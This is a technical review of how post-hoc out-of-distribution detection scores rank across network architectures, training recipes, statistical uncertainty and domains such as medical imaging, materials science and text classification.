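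In the CLIP study, either Mahalanobis or NegLabel was best or tied for best on 13 of the 16 datasets, based on the rounded results. This is strong evidence that the seven scores are not equally good, but it doesn't make either of those two a safe default. Mahalanobis has the lowest average FPR95, yet it ranks second-worst of the seven on ImageNet-1K.

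## How far does the ranking depend on the classifier being scored?

Every post-hoc score uses numbers that a trained network produces, so changing the network can change the ranking even if the test images stay the same. Most published ImageNet comparisons use a ResNet-50, often with the same downloaded weights.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

A convolutional network such as a ResNet passes small filters over an image, while a vision transformer cuts the image into patches and combines information from all of them. Zhang and colleagues tested a few strong scores on a ResNet-50 and two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. ASH and ReAct, the two best scores on the ResNet-50, did much worse on both transformers. The relative Mahalanobis score worked much better on the transformers than on the ResNet-50.

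The transformers classified about 81% of ID images correctly, compared with 76% for the ResNet-50, but they had no clear advantage in detection. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because most post-hoc scores are tailored to convolutional networks.

They show the transformer results only in a chart, but *TriScore* gives figures for the same three architectures and for RegNet, another convolutional network. The table shows the average of the near and far AUROCs on ImageNet-1K. GEN measures how spread out the softmax probabilities are, and SCALE, a successor to ASH, rescales the activations. CADRef measures how an input's features deviate from the class average, taking the output layer's weights into account.

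| | ResNet-50 | RegNet | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 80.6% | 87.1% | 79.8% | 81.5% |
| Energy | 82.7% | 92.1% | 70.7% | 77.3% |
| ReAct | 85.5% | 83.6% | 77.5% | 81.9% |
| ASH | 87.0% | 76.4% | 52.4% | 45.6% |
| SCALE | 88.9% | 91.1% | 67.0% | 70.7% |
| GEN | 83.3% | 92.8% | 83.8% | 85.0% |
| ViM | 82.4% | 90.2% | 84.9% | 84.2% |
| CADRef | 88.0% | 90.0% | 85.2% | 85.4% |

SCALE is best on the ResNet-50, GEN on RegNet, and CADRef on both transformers. Across the 15 existing scores in the full comparison, the rank correlation calculated from the printed AUROCs is 0.93 between the two transformers but only 0.14 between the two convolutional networks. It is −0.03 between ViT-B/16 and the ResNet-50, the usual test network, so the ranking on the ResNet-50 does not predict the ranking on ViT-B/16.

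RegNet's ranking is closer to ViT-B/16's (0.40) than to the ResNet-50's. The ResNet-50, on which researchers developed many of these scores, is the unusual one, so the main division here is not between convolutional networks and transformers.

### Why clipping and pruning can fail

ReAct caps the largest activations and ASH removes the smallest. *CORE* (2026) attributes ASH's failure on transformers to the distribution of their activations. A ResNet uses ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so many activations are small and ASH can remove them without losing much information. Transformers use LayerNorm, which rescales the features of each input and leaves them more evenly distributed. Removing most of them then also removes information that the classifier uses.

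Other studies report a similar pattern. *Towards Optimal Feature-Shaping Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) found that feature-shaping methods that did better on convolutional networks tended to do worse on other architectures. In *A Functional Data Perspective and Baseline On Multi-Layer Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), clipping the activations improved the paper's own method on convolutional networks but made it worse on transformers.

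The *TriScore* results support this explanation for pruning but not for clipping. Compared with plain energy, pruning with ASH lowers the AUROC by 18 points on ViT-B/16 and 32 points on Swin-T, while clipping with ReAct raises it by 7 and 5 points. ReAct ranks lower on transformers largely because it uses the energy score, which is weak there. Both methods do worse than plain energy on RegNet, although it is a convolutional network.

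Activation shaping can still work on transformers. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses theory to derive a different shaping function and reports the lowest false positive rate of all compared methods on two vision transformers. The paper was testing its own method, but the result suggests that the problem is the specific shaping rules that suited ResNets.

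Müller and Hein compared 16 scores on 44 ImageNet networks, using five of OpenOOD's outlier sets. ASH had an FPR95 of at least 88% on every network in the convolutional ConvNeXt and EfficientNetV2 families. The results also include two versions of ResNet-50, a highly accurate one and one from supervised contrastive training, which pulls together the features of images from the same class.

| FPR95 | ResNet-50, 80.9% accuracy | ResNet-50, contrastive training, 78.7% accuracy |
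|---|---|---|
| MSP | 72.0% | 54.0% |
| Energy | 95.9% | 47.3% |
| ReAct | 99.4% | 42.1% |
| ASH | 80.3% | 40.6% |
| ViM | 53.1% | 72.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 49.5% | 95.5% |

The Mahalanobis score is the best of the 16 scores on the first network and the worst on the second, where ASH is the best. The two networks have the same architecture, so the difference must come from how they were trained.

### One architecture, 56 training recipes

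Krumpl and colleagues studied this effect with their 56 versions of ResNet-50. The training methods included the original recipe, many kinds of image alteration, contrastive learning, and modern recipes designed for high accuracy. Another 15 networks came from adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small image changes meant to fool it. The researchers retuned the adjustable scores for each network, so outdated settings don't explain the results.

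They then estimated how much of the variation in AUROC came from each source. Apart from the outlier category, the largest source was the combination of network and method, at 21%. The network alone accounted for 10% and the method alone for 7%. The 21% is the variation left after accounting for the average performance of each network and each method. The reversal between ASH and Mahalanobis above is an example. According to the test statistics in the supplement by Krumpl and colleagues, random variation would produce only about 2.5%. Without the near outliers, on which most methods struggle, the combination's share rises to about a third.

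The supplement uses four training recipes to illustrate the problem, with iNaturalist as the outliers. MixUp trains a network on blends of two images, and CutMix pastes part of one image into another. TorchVision 2 is a modern recipe that combines both with other techniques.

| | Original | MixUp | CutMix | TorchVision 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76.2% | 77.6% | 78.6% | 80.9% |
| FPR95, maximum logit | 30.6% | 57.7% | 70.9% | 77.5% |
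| FPR95, ReAct | 16.8% | 40.5% | 58.5% | 88.6% |

Krumpl and colleagues don't state which class is positive for FPR95. Their code builds on OpenOOD, whose current version treats outliers as positive, so these are probably FPR95 (OOD positive) values.

The newer recipes change the pattern of activations that ReAct relies on. On the TorchVision 2 network, the average length of the feature vector is about a third of its original value, and more than 100 times as many activations are close to zero.

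This complicates the explanation in *CORE*. The highly accurate ResNet-50 in Müller and Hein's comparison has the same accuracy as the TorchVision 2 network and is probably the same one. If so, ASH did badly on a network with far more near-zero activations than the original, so having many of them isn't enough to make pruning work.

### Which scores are most stable?

Krumpl and colleagues ranked the 21 methods on each network and averaged the ranks. SCALE had the best average rank, 5.15, so it was often not the best choice. The results of SCALE, ASH and ReAct varied widely between networks, and all three performed at or near their best on the original network. Krumpl and colleagues interpret this as specialisation for the training recipe that researchers had probably used to develop the methods.

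The Gram matrix score had an average rank of 6.54 and was more consistent, with an AUROC that averaged only 1.7 points below its value on the original network. The AUROC of fDBD, which measures distance to the classifier's decision boundaries, fell by 2.2 points. Neither score depends much on the absolute size of the activations. Scores based on distances or feature statistics, such as KNN, relative Mahalanobis and Gram, also did better in a smaller test on four vision transformers.

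Gram's higher position in Krumpl and colleagues' results reflects changes in the software and the outliers as well as in the networks. In OpenOOD's own results for the original ResNet-50, Gram is one of the weakest methods, with AUROCs of 61.7% on near outliers and 79.7% on far ones. Krumpl and colleagues used another implementation, which follows the original Gram code more closely and includes features from intermediate layers. They also included extreme and synthetic outliers, on which Gram does well.

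### Does a more accurate classifier detect outliers better?

In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) argued that a classifier's accuracy on known classes strongly predicts how well it detects unknown ones. On small datasets with some classes held out, they found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy and AUROC. Across several ImageNet architectures, the correlation was 0.88 for hard outlier classes and 0.63 for easy ones. Within the ResNet family, it was at least 0.99 for both.

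They also tried to improve detection by improving the classifier. On TinyImageNet, longer training, stronger image alterations and label smoothing, which makes the target labels less certain, raised MSP's AUROC from 57.7% to 82.7%. A more complex method, ARPL+CS, had appeared much better than MSP. With similar training improvements, its average over six benchmarks differed from the maximum logit's by only 0.03 points. Part of the apparent progress in detection had therefore come from better-trained classifiers.

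Krumpl and colleagues found that, up to the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, more accurate networks tended to have higher AUROCs, with a rank correlation of 0.38. At or above that accuracy, the correlation was −0.082, which they describe as a slight decline. The same pattern appeared in FPR95.

The weak correlation understates the decline because it uses the separate results for every method and outlier category, and the large differences between these hide much of the network's effect. The supplement also lists each network's average AUROC. Among the 27 networks at least as accurate as the original, the rank correlation calculated from these averages is about −0.58. The nine networks above 79% accuracy have an average AUROC of 82.0%, compared with 89.1% for the original.

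Higher accuracy itself doesn't seem to be the cause. Training with AugMix's altered images raised both accuracy (to 77.6%) and average AUROC (to 89.7%). Krumpl and colleagues found no significant correlation between accuracy and AUROC within the groups of networks trained with image alterations, contrastive learning or modern recipes. The rise at lower accuracies comes mainly from the adversarially trained networks, whose accuracy falls as low as 54.6%.

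The disagreement with Vaze and colleagues is smaller than it looks because the two studies varied different things. ResNets differ mainly in depth, so the near-perfect correlation within that family shows the effect of making networks larger. Krumpl and colleagues kept the size fixed and changed the training. A larger network may be better at both tasks, while a new training recipe for the same network improves one and harms the other. The effect of a training change also depends on the starting classifier. Label smoothing and stronger image alterations helped the weak classifier on TinyImageNet, but they are also part of the TorchVision 2 recipe.

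The choice of scores may explain some of the difference as well. Krumpl and colleagues point out that earlier studies relied mostly on MSP and a few other simple scores. MSP separates outliers from correctly classified ID images with an average AUROC of 90.7%, but from misclassified ones with only 67.7%. For a classifier with accuracy *a*,

AUROC = *a* × 90.7% + (1 − *a*) × 67.7%.

If nothing else changed, raising accuracy from 70% to 80% would add 2.3 points of AUROC. Gram's AUROC would stay the same, because it is 89.7% for both correctly and incorrectly classified ID images.

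Comparisons between architectures can also confuse the effect of accuracy with that of pretraining. Müller and Hein report an accuracy of 86.3% for a ConvNeXt-B pretrained on ImageNet-21K and 86.1% for a ConvNeXtV2-L without that pretraining, but MSP's FPR95 is 41.7% on the first and 58.6% on the second. The pretrained network may have an unfair advantage, because the classes in SSB-hard come from ImageNet-21K. Vaze and colleagues similarly warn that their own transformer had seen some of the supposedly unknown classes in pretraining.

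### How normalisation changes the Mahalanobis score's standing

A weakness that appears only on some networks can sometimes be repaired. The Mahalanobis score treats the features of each class as normally distributed, with the same covariance for every class. If this were true, the feature vectors within a class would all have similar lengths. Müller and Hein found that the lengths vary far more than this on networks where the score does badly, such as the transformer SwinV2-B.

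A simplified example shows why length matters. Suppose the class averages are (3, 0) and (0, 3) and the covariance is the identity matrix, so the Mahalanobis distance is the ordinary squared distance. An outlier at (4, 4) is 1² + 4² = 17 from either average. An outlier at (2, 2) points in the same direction but is only 1² + 2² = 5 from either average, so a detector is more likely to accept it.

SwinV2-B shows the same effect. Inputs with short feature vectors looked like ID data whether or not they were, and many outliers had short vectors. Detection improved when Müller and Hein lengthened the outliers' vectors and got worse when they shortened them.

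Mahalanobis++ divides every feature vector by its length before estimating the averages and the covariance, and does the same to each test input's feature vector. Both outliers in the example then become (0.71, 0.71). On SwinV2-B, this lowered the FPR95 on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%. It also helped on simple synthetic images, such as plain black ones, which tend to produce short feature vectors. The ordinary score had an FPR95 of 10% or more on 10 of 17 such tests, while Mahalanobis++ stayed below 10% on all of them.

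The change also affects the ranking. On SwinV2-B, averaged over the five outlier sets, the ordinary Mahalanobis score ranks 11th of the 14 scores that don't use the new normalisation, while Mahalanobis++, which does use it, beats all 14. Across the 44 networks, normalisation lowers the Mahalanobis score's average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9%, and Mahalanobis++ is the best of the 16 scores on 30 of them.

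Normalisation worsened detection on three networks. Two are vision transformers whose training had already produced feature vectors of similar lengths, and their FPR95 rose by almost three points. The third is the highly accurate ResNet-50. On the ResNet-50 with contrastive training, normalisation cut the FPR95 from 95.5% to 44.5%, but ASH did better at 40.6%. Testing only this network would therefore not have identified the strongest method in the study.

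Müller and Hein developed Mahalanobis++ themselves, but they tested it on 44 networks, which makes the result more convincing than a win on one backbone. The averages still depend on which networks they chose. Only four are ResNets, and many are large and have extra pretraining.

### What can a test on one backbone support?

A test on one backbone supports a claim about one set of trained weights, which is useful to anyone who plans to use them. ASH performs well on the original ResNet-50, and Krumpl and colleagues advise that top-ranked methods usually remain reliable for networks with standard training. But ASH's results don't extend to every ResNet-50, let alone to other architectures.

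The number of backbones is a poor measure of how varied a test is. Adding a second transformer to the *TriScore* comparison changed the ranking very little, while in Müller and Hein's comparison, a second ResNet-50 with different training reversed it. A general claim about the ranking therefore requires networks that differ in both architecture and training, with separate results for each network.

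Tests on several backbones also need strong competing methods. *Sparsity as a Key* (2026) applies its own method to DINOv2, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T and concludes that the method's effectiveness doesn't depend on a specific backbone. On DINOv2, however, it reports no results for other methods because published results were lacking. The DINOv2 results can show that the method works on that backbone, but not that it works better than the alternatives.

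The *TriScore* comparison also comes from the developers of one of the methods. They openly report mixed results for their method on ordinary outliers, where seven of the 15 existing scores have a higher average AUROC over the four backbones. Their method leads on ImageNet images altered to fool the classifier, the test the paper emphasises.

TriScore's AUROC on ordinary outliers is at least 80% on every backbone, which the paper also presents as an advantage. But six of the existing scores have a higher minimum, including CADRef at 85.2%. The comparison includes no Mahalanobis score, although Zhang and colleagues had found the relative version well suited to transformers. A developer with a transformer would need to test the relative Mahalanobis score too before choosing CADRef.

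## Which differences between methods are large enough to trust?

In the TriScore comparison, CADRef leads GEN by 0.4 points of AUROC on Swin-T. A gap that small might disappear with other test photographs or a second training run of the same network. Every published result depends on four things that could have turned out differently:

- The test images are a sample from a larger population.
- Training starts from random weights and uses the images in random order, so repeating it produces a different network.
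- A score's settings depend on the data used to tune them.
- The outlier datasets are a small selection from the many that someone could have used.

A published error bar usually covers only one of these.

### Sampled test images

Suppose the score and its threshold are fixed, and a share *p* of all possible outliers would pass. The number that pass in a random sample of *n* then has a variance of *np*(1 − *p*). Dividing the number by *n* gives the measured FPR95, so its standard error is

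√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

The standard error of a measured rate *p* is largest when *p* is 50%. For the 655 images in Fi-ImageNet-1K, Rozumnyi and colleagues calculate a maximum standard error of 1.95 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval extends less than four points either way. NINCO is nine times as large, and EVA02-L's best result on it (16.9%) has a standard error of 0.5 points.

Rozumnyi and colleagues checked the formula by drawing 1,000 random subsets of 655 images from each of 14 other outlier datasets. On NINCO, EVA02-L's FPR95 averaged 16.90% over the subsets, against 16.89% on the full dataset. The standard deviation was 1.36 points, close to the formula's 1.38 after a correction for drawing from a finite dataset. The ranking of the 21 scores on a subset was usually close to their ranking on the full dataset, with an average correlation of at least 0.95. But 655 images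 are too few to separate the best scores reliably. On Fi-ImageNet-1K, the top two are within 0.6 points of each other on five of the eight backbones.

The formula treats the threshold as exact, but the threshold is also estimated from a sample. With *N* ID images, the share of all ID inputs that the threshold accepts has a standard error of √(0.95 × 0.05 / *N*). That is 0.1 percentage points for the 48,365 ID images used with Fi-ImageNet-1K, but 1.4 points for 250 images. The error this causes in FPR95 can be larger. For the equal-spread detector from the earlier example, accepting one more point of ID inputs means accepting about 3.6 more points of outliers, so using 250 ID images would add a standard error of about five points to FPR95.

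The formula also assumes that the images are independent, but NINCO has only 64 classes, and images of the same class tend to be detected or missed together. If FPR95 varied between classes with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average over 64 classes would estimate FPR95 on new classes with a standard error of about three points rather than 0.5.

### Comparing two scores on the same images

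Two scores can have overlapping confidence intervals and still differ reliably, because they are evaluated on the same images. Suppose score A accepts 426 of 655 outliers (65.0%) and score B accepts 446 (68.1%). If the results came from separate samples, the gap of 3.1 points would have a standard error of 2.6 points. But when the scores share images, only the images on which they disagree affect the gap. If B alone accepts 30 images and A alone accepts 10, the standard error is about √40 / 655, or 1.0 point, which makes the gap convincing. If those numbers are 110 and 90, the standard error is about √200 / 655, or 2.2 points, which is too large for the same gap to be convincing.

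A paired bootstrap makes this comparison without a special formula:

1. Draw as many outliers as the test contains, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. Do the same with the ID images.
2. Set each score's threshold again on the drawn ID images, and calculate both FPR95 values.
3. Record the difference between them.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the differences as the interval.

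If the interval for the difference between two methods excludes zero, the choice of test images is an unlikely explanation for the difference. Resampling also works for AUROC, and it accounts for error in the threshold. Resampling whole classes instead of single images accounts for the similarity between images in the same class. The network, settings and datasets stay fixed, so the interval doesn't measure how much they matter.

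### Repeated training runs

OpenOOD's three training runs show how much a result can vary between runs. On the near group for CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues report a mean AUROC (± standard deviation) of 87.58 ± 0.46 for energy and 87.52 ± 0.47 for the maximum logit. If the runs are independent, the gap between two three-run averages has a standard error of √((*s*₁² + *s*₂²) / 3), where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations. The table applies this formula to several gaps.

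| Near outliers | AUROCs | Gap | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: KNN over energy | 90.64, 87.58 | 3.06 | 0.29 | 10.6 |
| CIFAR-10: KNN over relative Mahalanobis | 90.64, 89.80 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 4.2 |
| CIFAR-10: ViM over MSP | 88.68, 88.03 | 0.65 | 0.22 | 3.0 |
| CIFAR-10: MSP over energy | 88.03, 87.58 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10: energy over maximum logit | 87.58, 87.52 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.2 |
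| ImageNet-200: TempScale over MSP | 83.69, 83.34 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 8.4 |

Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, so the gap between two methods needs to be about three times its estimated uncertainty, instead of the usual two. KNN's two leads meet this threshold, ViM's is borderline, and the order of MSP, energy and the maximum logit is unsettled. No fixed cut-off in points works for every benchmark, since a gap of 0.35 points is clear on ImageNet-200 but a gap of 0.45 points is not clear on CIFAR-10.

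These post-hoc scores were computed on the same three networks, so a paired comparison would be better here too. Energy might beat the maximum logit by 0.06 points on every network, which would make the difference repeatable but still too small to matter. Checking this would require the three separate results, because the printed averages and spreads don't show the difference on each network.

ASH leads ReAct by 0.8 points on near outliers for ImageNet-1K, but that result comes from a single network, so it can't be compared with the variation between training runs. Repeating a run also measures only the variation due to randomness in training, not the effect of changing the training recipe. Average AUROC varied by several points across the recipes that Krumpl and colleagues compared.

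### Tuning data and the choice of datasets

Experimenters can repeat the tuning search with several tuning sets and report the spread, as they would with repeated training runs. Results still depend on the choice of tuning data when the tuning images are artificial noise, because someone must choose how strong the noise is. Mondal and colleagues found that this choice, which papers rarely discuss, changes the results considerably. They tune at several noise levels and keep the level that does best on freshly drawn tuning images.

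The choice of outlier dataset usually affects results more than the sampling of images within it. In the subset experiment by Rozumnyi and colleagues, the spread between datasets was 7 to 11 times the average sampling error. A benchmark with two near-OOD datasets can therefore give a narrow bootstrap interval for a gap that reverses on a third. Two datasets are too few to estimate the variation between datasets, so the best evidence is a gap with the same sign on each of many datasets.

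### Averages, ranks and worst cases

How results from many datasets are combined can determine which score ranks first. This table gives invented AUROC values for three scores on four outlier sets.

| | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 | Mean AUROC | Mean rank | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | 90% | 85% | 80% | 75% | **82.5%** | 2.0 | 75% |
| Score B | 91% | 86% | 81% | 60% | 79.5% | **1.5** | 60% |
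| Score C | 88% | 83% | 79% | 76% | 81.5% | 2.5 | **76%** |

Score A has the highest mean, score B the best average rank and score C the best worst case. The mean reflects the size of each gap, so one unusual dataset can dominate it. Average rank doesn't depend on gap size, so each of B's one-point wins counts as much as its 15-point loss to A. The worst case suits a system for which any serious failure is unacceptable, but it depends on a single dataset and can't improve as more are added.

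Average ranks also depend on which other scores are in the comparison. Suppose we add three weak scores that come last on sets 1 to 3 but land between A and B on set 4. Score B falls from third to sixth on set 4, and its average rank becomes 2.25. A now has the best average rank, although neither score has changed.

### The best of many scores

Reporting the lowest FPR95 from 21 scores is optimistic, partly because the lowest result may be due to luck. The same problem arises when someone tries many variants of a score and publishes the best. If the 21 scores were equally good and had independent sampling errors of 1.86 points, the lowest FPR95 would be about 3.5 points too low. The real bias is smaller because the scores are evaluated on the same test images, so their errors tend to be correlated.

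The other reason is that developers have to choose a score before they see the outliers. EVA02-L's average FPR95 of 21.2% over the 14 older outlier sets draws on results from seven different scores, so no single score achieves it. How much FPR95 rises when one score is used throughout depends on the score. On Fi-ImageNet-1K, taking the best score for each of the eight backbones gives an average of 69.7%. According to the full results, using the same score for all eight gives 70.3% with relative Mahalanobis on normalised features, 73.3% with energy and 78.4% with MSP.

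Rozumnyi and colleagues use the best results to argue that their dataset is hard for every score. Those results are optimistic, which works against the argument by making the dataset look easier. The same figures would be a misleading forecast of a detector's performance. To forecast performance, an experimenter can choose the score on some outlier datasets and report its result on others.

### Choosing a score without labelled outliers

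In *MetaOOD*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) try to choose a detector for a new dataset pair from results on earlier pairs. A language model converts short descriptions of the datasets and of 11 detectors into vectors. A regression model learns to predict AUROC from these vectors, and the system picks the detector with the highest predicted AUROC. The system needs no labelled outliers, but it needs a description of the outlier dataset, which a developer often won't have.

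On 24 test pairs of ID and outlier datasets, MetaOOD had a better average rank than 11 alternatives. These included MSP, ODIN, a random choice, an average of all the detectors, and the detector with the best past average. All the differences were statistically significant, but the pairs aren't independent because they share a few ID datasets. The outlier dataset Textures appears in both the training and test groups.

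The published AUROCs show the most a selector could gain by choosing a detector for each pair of datasets. OpenMax measures how far an input's logits lie from the class centres. Always using it gives an average AUROC of 85.7% across the 15 pairs that combine CIFAR-100, ImageNet or Fashion-MNIST with the five outlier sets from OpenOOD's ImageNet benchmark. Choosing the best detector for each pair with hindsight gives 88.7%. Most of that difference comes from Fashion-MNIST, and on the other two ID datasets hindsight gains less than one point. The language model GPT-4o mini, given only the descriptions, chose OpenMax every time and came third among the selectors.

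*M3OOD* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to video, with nine detectors and 12 test pairs. M3OOD had the best average rank, but its advantage over two of the ten alternatives wasn't significant. One of those two finds the most similar earlier dataset and uses the detector that did best on it. GPT-4o mini did poorly this time.

Averaging all the detectors did badly in both studies. By contrast, *MSAD* (2025), a study of anomalies in time series, reports that choosing a single detector did worse than averaging on unfamiliar kinds of data. The quality of the detectors probably explains much of this difference, since a few that rank inputs backwards can ruin an average.

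*SABRE* (Wisell and Sekeh, 2026) deals with such detectors directly, but it uses labelled outliers. The system has nine detectors for CLIP-type networks and three language-model agents. One agent picks up to three detectors for each image, and another summarises the evidence. The third measures each detector's AUROC, *A*, on about 150 labelled images from the new setting and gives it a weight of max(0, 2*A* − 1), which is zero for a detector no better than chance. The table shows results for images of bowel tissue, on which MSP's AUROC was about 30%.

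| | Detectors run per image | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The one detector that did best on the test | 1 | 79.9% |
| All nine detectors, measured weights | 9 | 78.7% |
| Random choice of detectors, measured weights | 2.3 | 76.6% |
| SABRE | 2.6 | 76.3% |
| All nine detectors, equal weights | 9 | 68.6% |

Choosing detectors at random worked as well as having a language model choose them, so the gain comes from the labelled sample. The table doesn't include the simpler rule of using whichever detector does best on that sample.

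In a paired bootstrap on 250 ID images and 250 outliers, the weights improved SABRE significantly, by 24.5 points. But the bootstrap kept the labelled sample fixed, and the result also depends on that sample. SABRE's AUROC was 78.1% with 50 labelled images and 72.0% with 200, although more labels should not lower it.

A developer without labelled outliers could instead compare scores on held-out known classes, using the retrained networks that Mondal and colleagues use for tuning. This needs no outside data, but it mainly tests near outliers, so it would reveal little about how a score responds to images from a broken camera.

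### What another team needs to check a result

A result is checkable if its authors publish at least the following:

- The exact network weights and image preprocessing. "ResNet-50" is not enough, so Rozumnyi and colleagues list a checkpoint name for every pretrained network.
- The list of test images, including any that the authors removed, and the version of the benchmark.
- The code for the score, its final settings, the data used to tune them, and the number of variants tried.
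- The positive class for FPR95 and AUPR, and the images that set the threshold.
- The result and number of images for each outlier dataset, with a paired interval for each important gap.
- The result of each training run, or a statement that there was only one.

OpenOOD publishes its scripts, configuration files and results for each dataset. The most useful addition would be a file with every test image's identifier, score and predicted label. For Fi-ImageNet-1K, this file would have about 49,000 rows for each combination of score and network. Another team could then recalculate any metric, run a paired bootstrap against its own score, or leave out images it considers mislabelled without running the original network.

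## Do the tests and rankings carry over to text, medicine and large pretrained models?

Researchers developed most post-hoc scores on classifiers of everyday photographs. The metrics work for any kind of input because they need only two lists of scores, but the rankings may not carry over. In some fields it is also unclear which inputs should count as outliers.

### Medical images

Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, tested 24 post-hoc scores on three medical benchmarks built from 14 datasets.

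| What the classifier does | Covariate shift | Near outliers | Far outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds dividing cells in tissue slides (3 classes) | Other scanners | Other cancers, in humans and dogs | Cervical and breast cells with other stains |
| Recognises instruments in gallbladder surgery (7 classes) | Smoke | Other instruments and operations | Bowel polyps, eye surgery |
| Tells healthy brains from Alzheimer's disease in MRI scans (2 classes) | Another scanner or type of MRI | Strokes, tumours, CT scans | Hearts, abdomens |

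The CT scans show the same patients as the MRI scans, so the known labels still apply. But Gutbrod and colleagues count the CT scans as near-OOD, because a classifier trained on MRI would probably be unreliable on them. They also want detectors to flag covariate shift, although OpenOOD's full-spectrum test penalises detectors that do so. They argue that hospitals often have too little data to train a classifier that works on images from a new scanner, so a warning may be more useful.

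The table compares their near-OOD AUROCs with those of Zhang and colleagues for ImageNet-1K.

| | Tissue | Surgery | Brain | Medical average | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, multi-layer | 91.8% | 97.1% | 99.5% | 96.1% | 49.7% |
| ViM | 62.7% | 81.1% | 98.4% | 80.7% | 72.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 63.2% | 76.5% | 96.2% | 78.6% | 55.4% |
| KNN | 61.6% | 55.4% | 97.7% | 71.6% | 71.1% |
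| Relative Mahalanobis | 52.2% | 67.7% | 71.7% | 63.9% | 77.0% |
| ASH | 56.0% | 40.2% | 76.5% | 57.6% | 78.2% |
| MSP | 55.9% | 50.2% | 53.5% | 53.2% | 76.0% |
| Energy | 56.9% | 40.2% | 49.4% | 48.8% | 75.9% |

Across the 17 methods that both studies tested, the rankings on medical images and ImageNet-1K have a rank correlation of −0.43, calculated from the printed averages. The best method on medical images is the worst on ImageNet-1K. Using the ImageNet-1K ranking to choose a score for a hospital would have given worse results than choosing at random.

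Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that feature-based scores work better on medical images because these images vary less and have fewer classes, but they do not settle the cause. The number of classes does limit the scores that use logits. With two classes, softmax depends only on the difference between the logits, so MSP, TempScale and GEN rank the brain scans in the same order and have identical AUROCs.

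### New disease or new scanner?

Much of the multi-layer Mahalanobis score's success comes from differences in equipment. The score uses early layers of the network, which respond to colours and edges. Two of the seven near-OOD tissue sets come from the same laboratory and scanner as the ID data, and the other five differ in scanner or staining. The averages below come from the full results of *OpenMIBOOD*.

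| AUROC | Same equipment (2 sets) | Different equipment (5 sets) |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, multi-layer | 72.6% | 99.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 58.1% | 65.3% |
| ViM | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| KNN | 56.9% | 63.5% |
| Energy | 57.9% | 56.4% |
| MSP | 56.9% | 55.5% |

When only the type of cancer changes, ViM and KNN lose their advantage over MSP. The multi-layer score still leads, but it learns its layer weights from validation outliers that come from the same datasets as the test outliers. Lee and Kang showed that this can inflate results.

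In the surgery benchmark, the far outliers were harder to detect than the near ones for 19 of the 24 scores. Many scores also had AUROCs well below 50%, partly because the classifier was overconfident. Its average confidence was 79% when it labelled an ID image as a grasper, but 94% for images of robotic surgery on pigs. The choice of ID images may also have contributed. All 427 test frames come from a single operation that the network hadn't seen in training, so anything unusual about that operation affects every result in the benchmark.

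The false positive rates that Gutbrod and colleagues print for individual datasets in the tissue benchmark must be FPR95 (OOD positive), the share of ID images flagged. The benchmark has 251 ID test images, and these rates are multiples of 1/251. However, the paper describes FPR@95 as the rate when 95% of ID data is correctly classified, which suggests the ID-positive version.

### Predicting the properties of materials

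Some scientific models predict a number instead of a class, so they have no softmax output and MSP doesn't apply. In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) tested 15 detectors that use the features of such models. The models were graph neural networks, which represent a material as a network of atoms, and they predicted properties such as the refractive index.

A simple rule, such as whether a material is an oxide, split each dataset into two groups. The larger group served as the ID data and the smaller one as the outliers. Five prediction tasks, four network designs and 15 rules gave 300 combinations, of which 264 had enough outliers for a test.

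Every detector had a median AUROC within one percentage point of chance (50%). The best one, which compares the direction of an input's features with that of the training data's features, had a mean AUROC of 53.1%.

To find out why, Yu and colleagues trained linear classifiers on labelled ID and OOD features. On three of the five tasks, these classifiers also did no better than chance, so the features seem to contain little information about the shift. This makes sense for a property like the bulk modulus, which measures resistance to compression, because a network may be able to predict it from density and average bond stiffness without encoding which elements are present.

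On the other two tasks, the linear classifiers averaged 60% and came close to 100% in some settings. Yu and colleagues conclude that the detectors miss information that the features contain. The evidence for this is weaker, because the best detector averaged only three to four points lower.

The choice of outliers matters here as well. In 111 of the 264 settings, the network's predictions were at least as accurate on the outliers as on the ID data, so missing those outliers would have done little harm. In the remaining settings, the best detector's AUROC tended to be higher when the network's error on outliers exceeded its ID error by more. But the detectors were poor at finding bad predictions directly. In a risk-coverage test, rejecting the inputs with the most OOD-like scores achieved at most 37% of the improvement over random rejection that an ideal ranking would achieve.

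*MOOD* didn't include ensembles or detectors that use earlier layers, so it doesn't rule out post-hoc detection for these models. But it shows that a detector's good results on photographs are no reason to expect it to work well for these models.

### Near and far outliers in text

Text classifiers often sort messages by topic or by intent (what the user wants). *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) used requests to a digital assistant from the dataset CLINC150. It treated half of the banking intents as ID and the other half as near outliers. For example, a request to transfer money could be ID and a question about an account balance OOD. It split travel intents the same way. Far outliers came from other datasets. For a classifier that sorts reviews into positive and negative, for example, they included general-knowledge questions.

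The LLaMA language models tested had 7 to 65 billion parameters and had not yet been trained on the known classes. The Mahalanobis and cosine scores compared the model's features for the last token (a word or part of one) with those of in-distribution text. MSP and energy used the model's outputs for the first token of each class name.

| AUROC | Mahalanobis | Cosine | MSP | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
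| Far: reviews, 7 billion | 99.1% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| Far: newsgroup topics, 7 billion | 99.7% | 99.8% | 44.1% | 57.1% |
| Near: banking, 7 billion | 89.6% | 89.1% | 72.0% | 72.2% |
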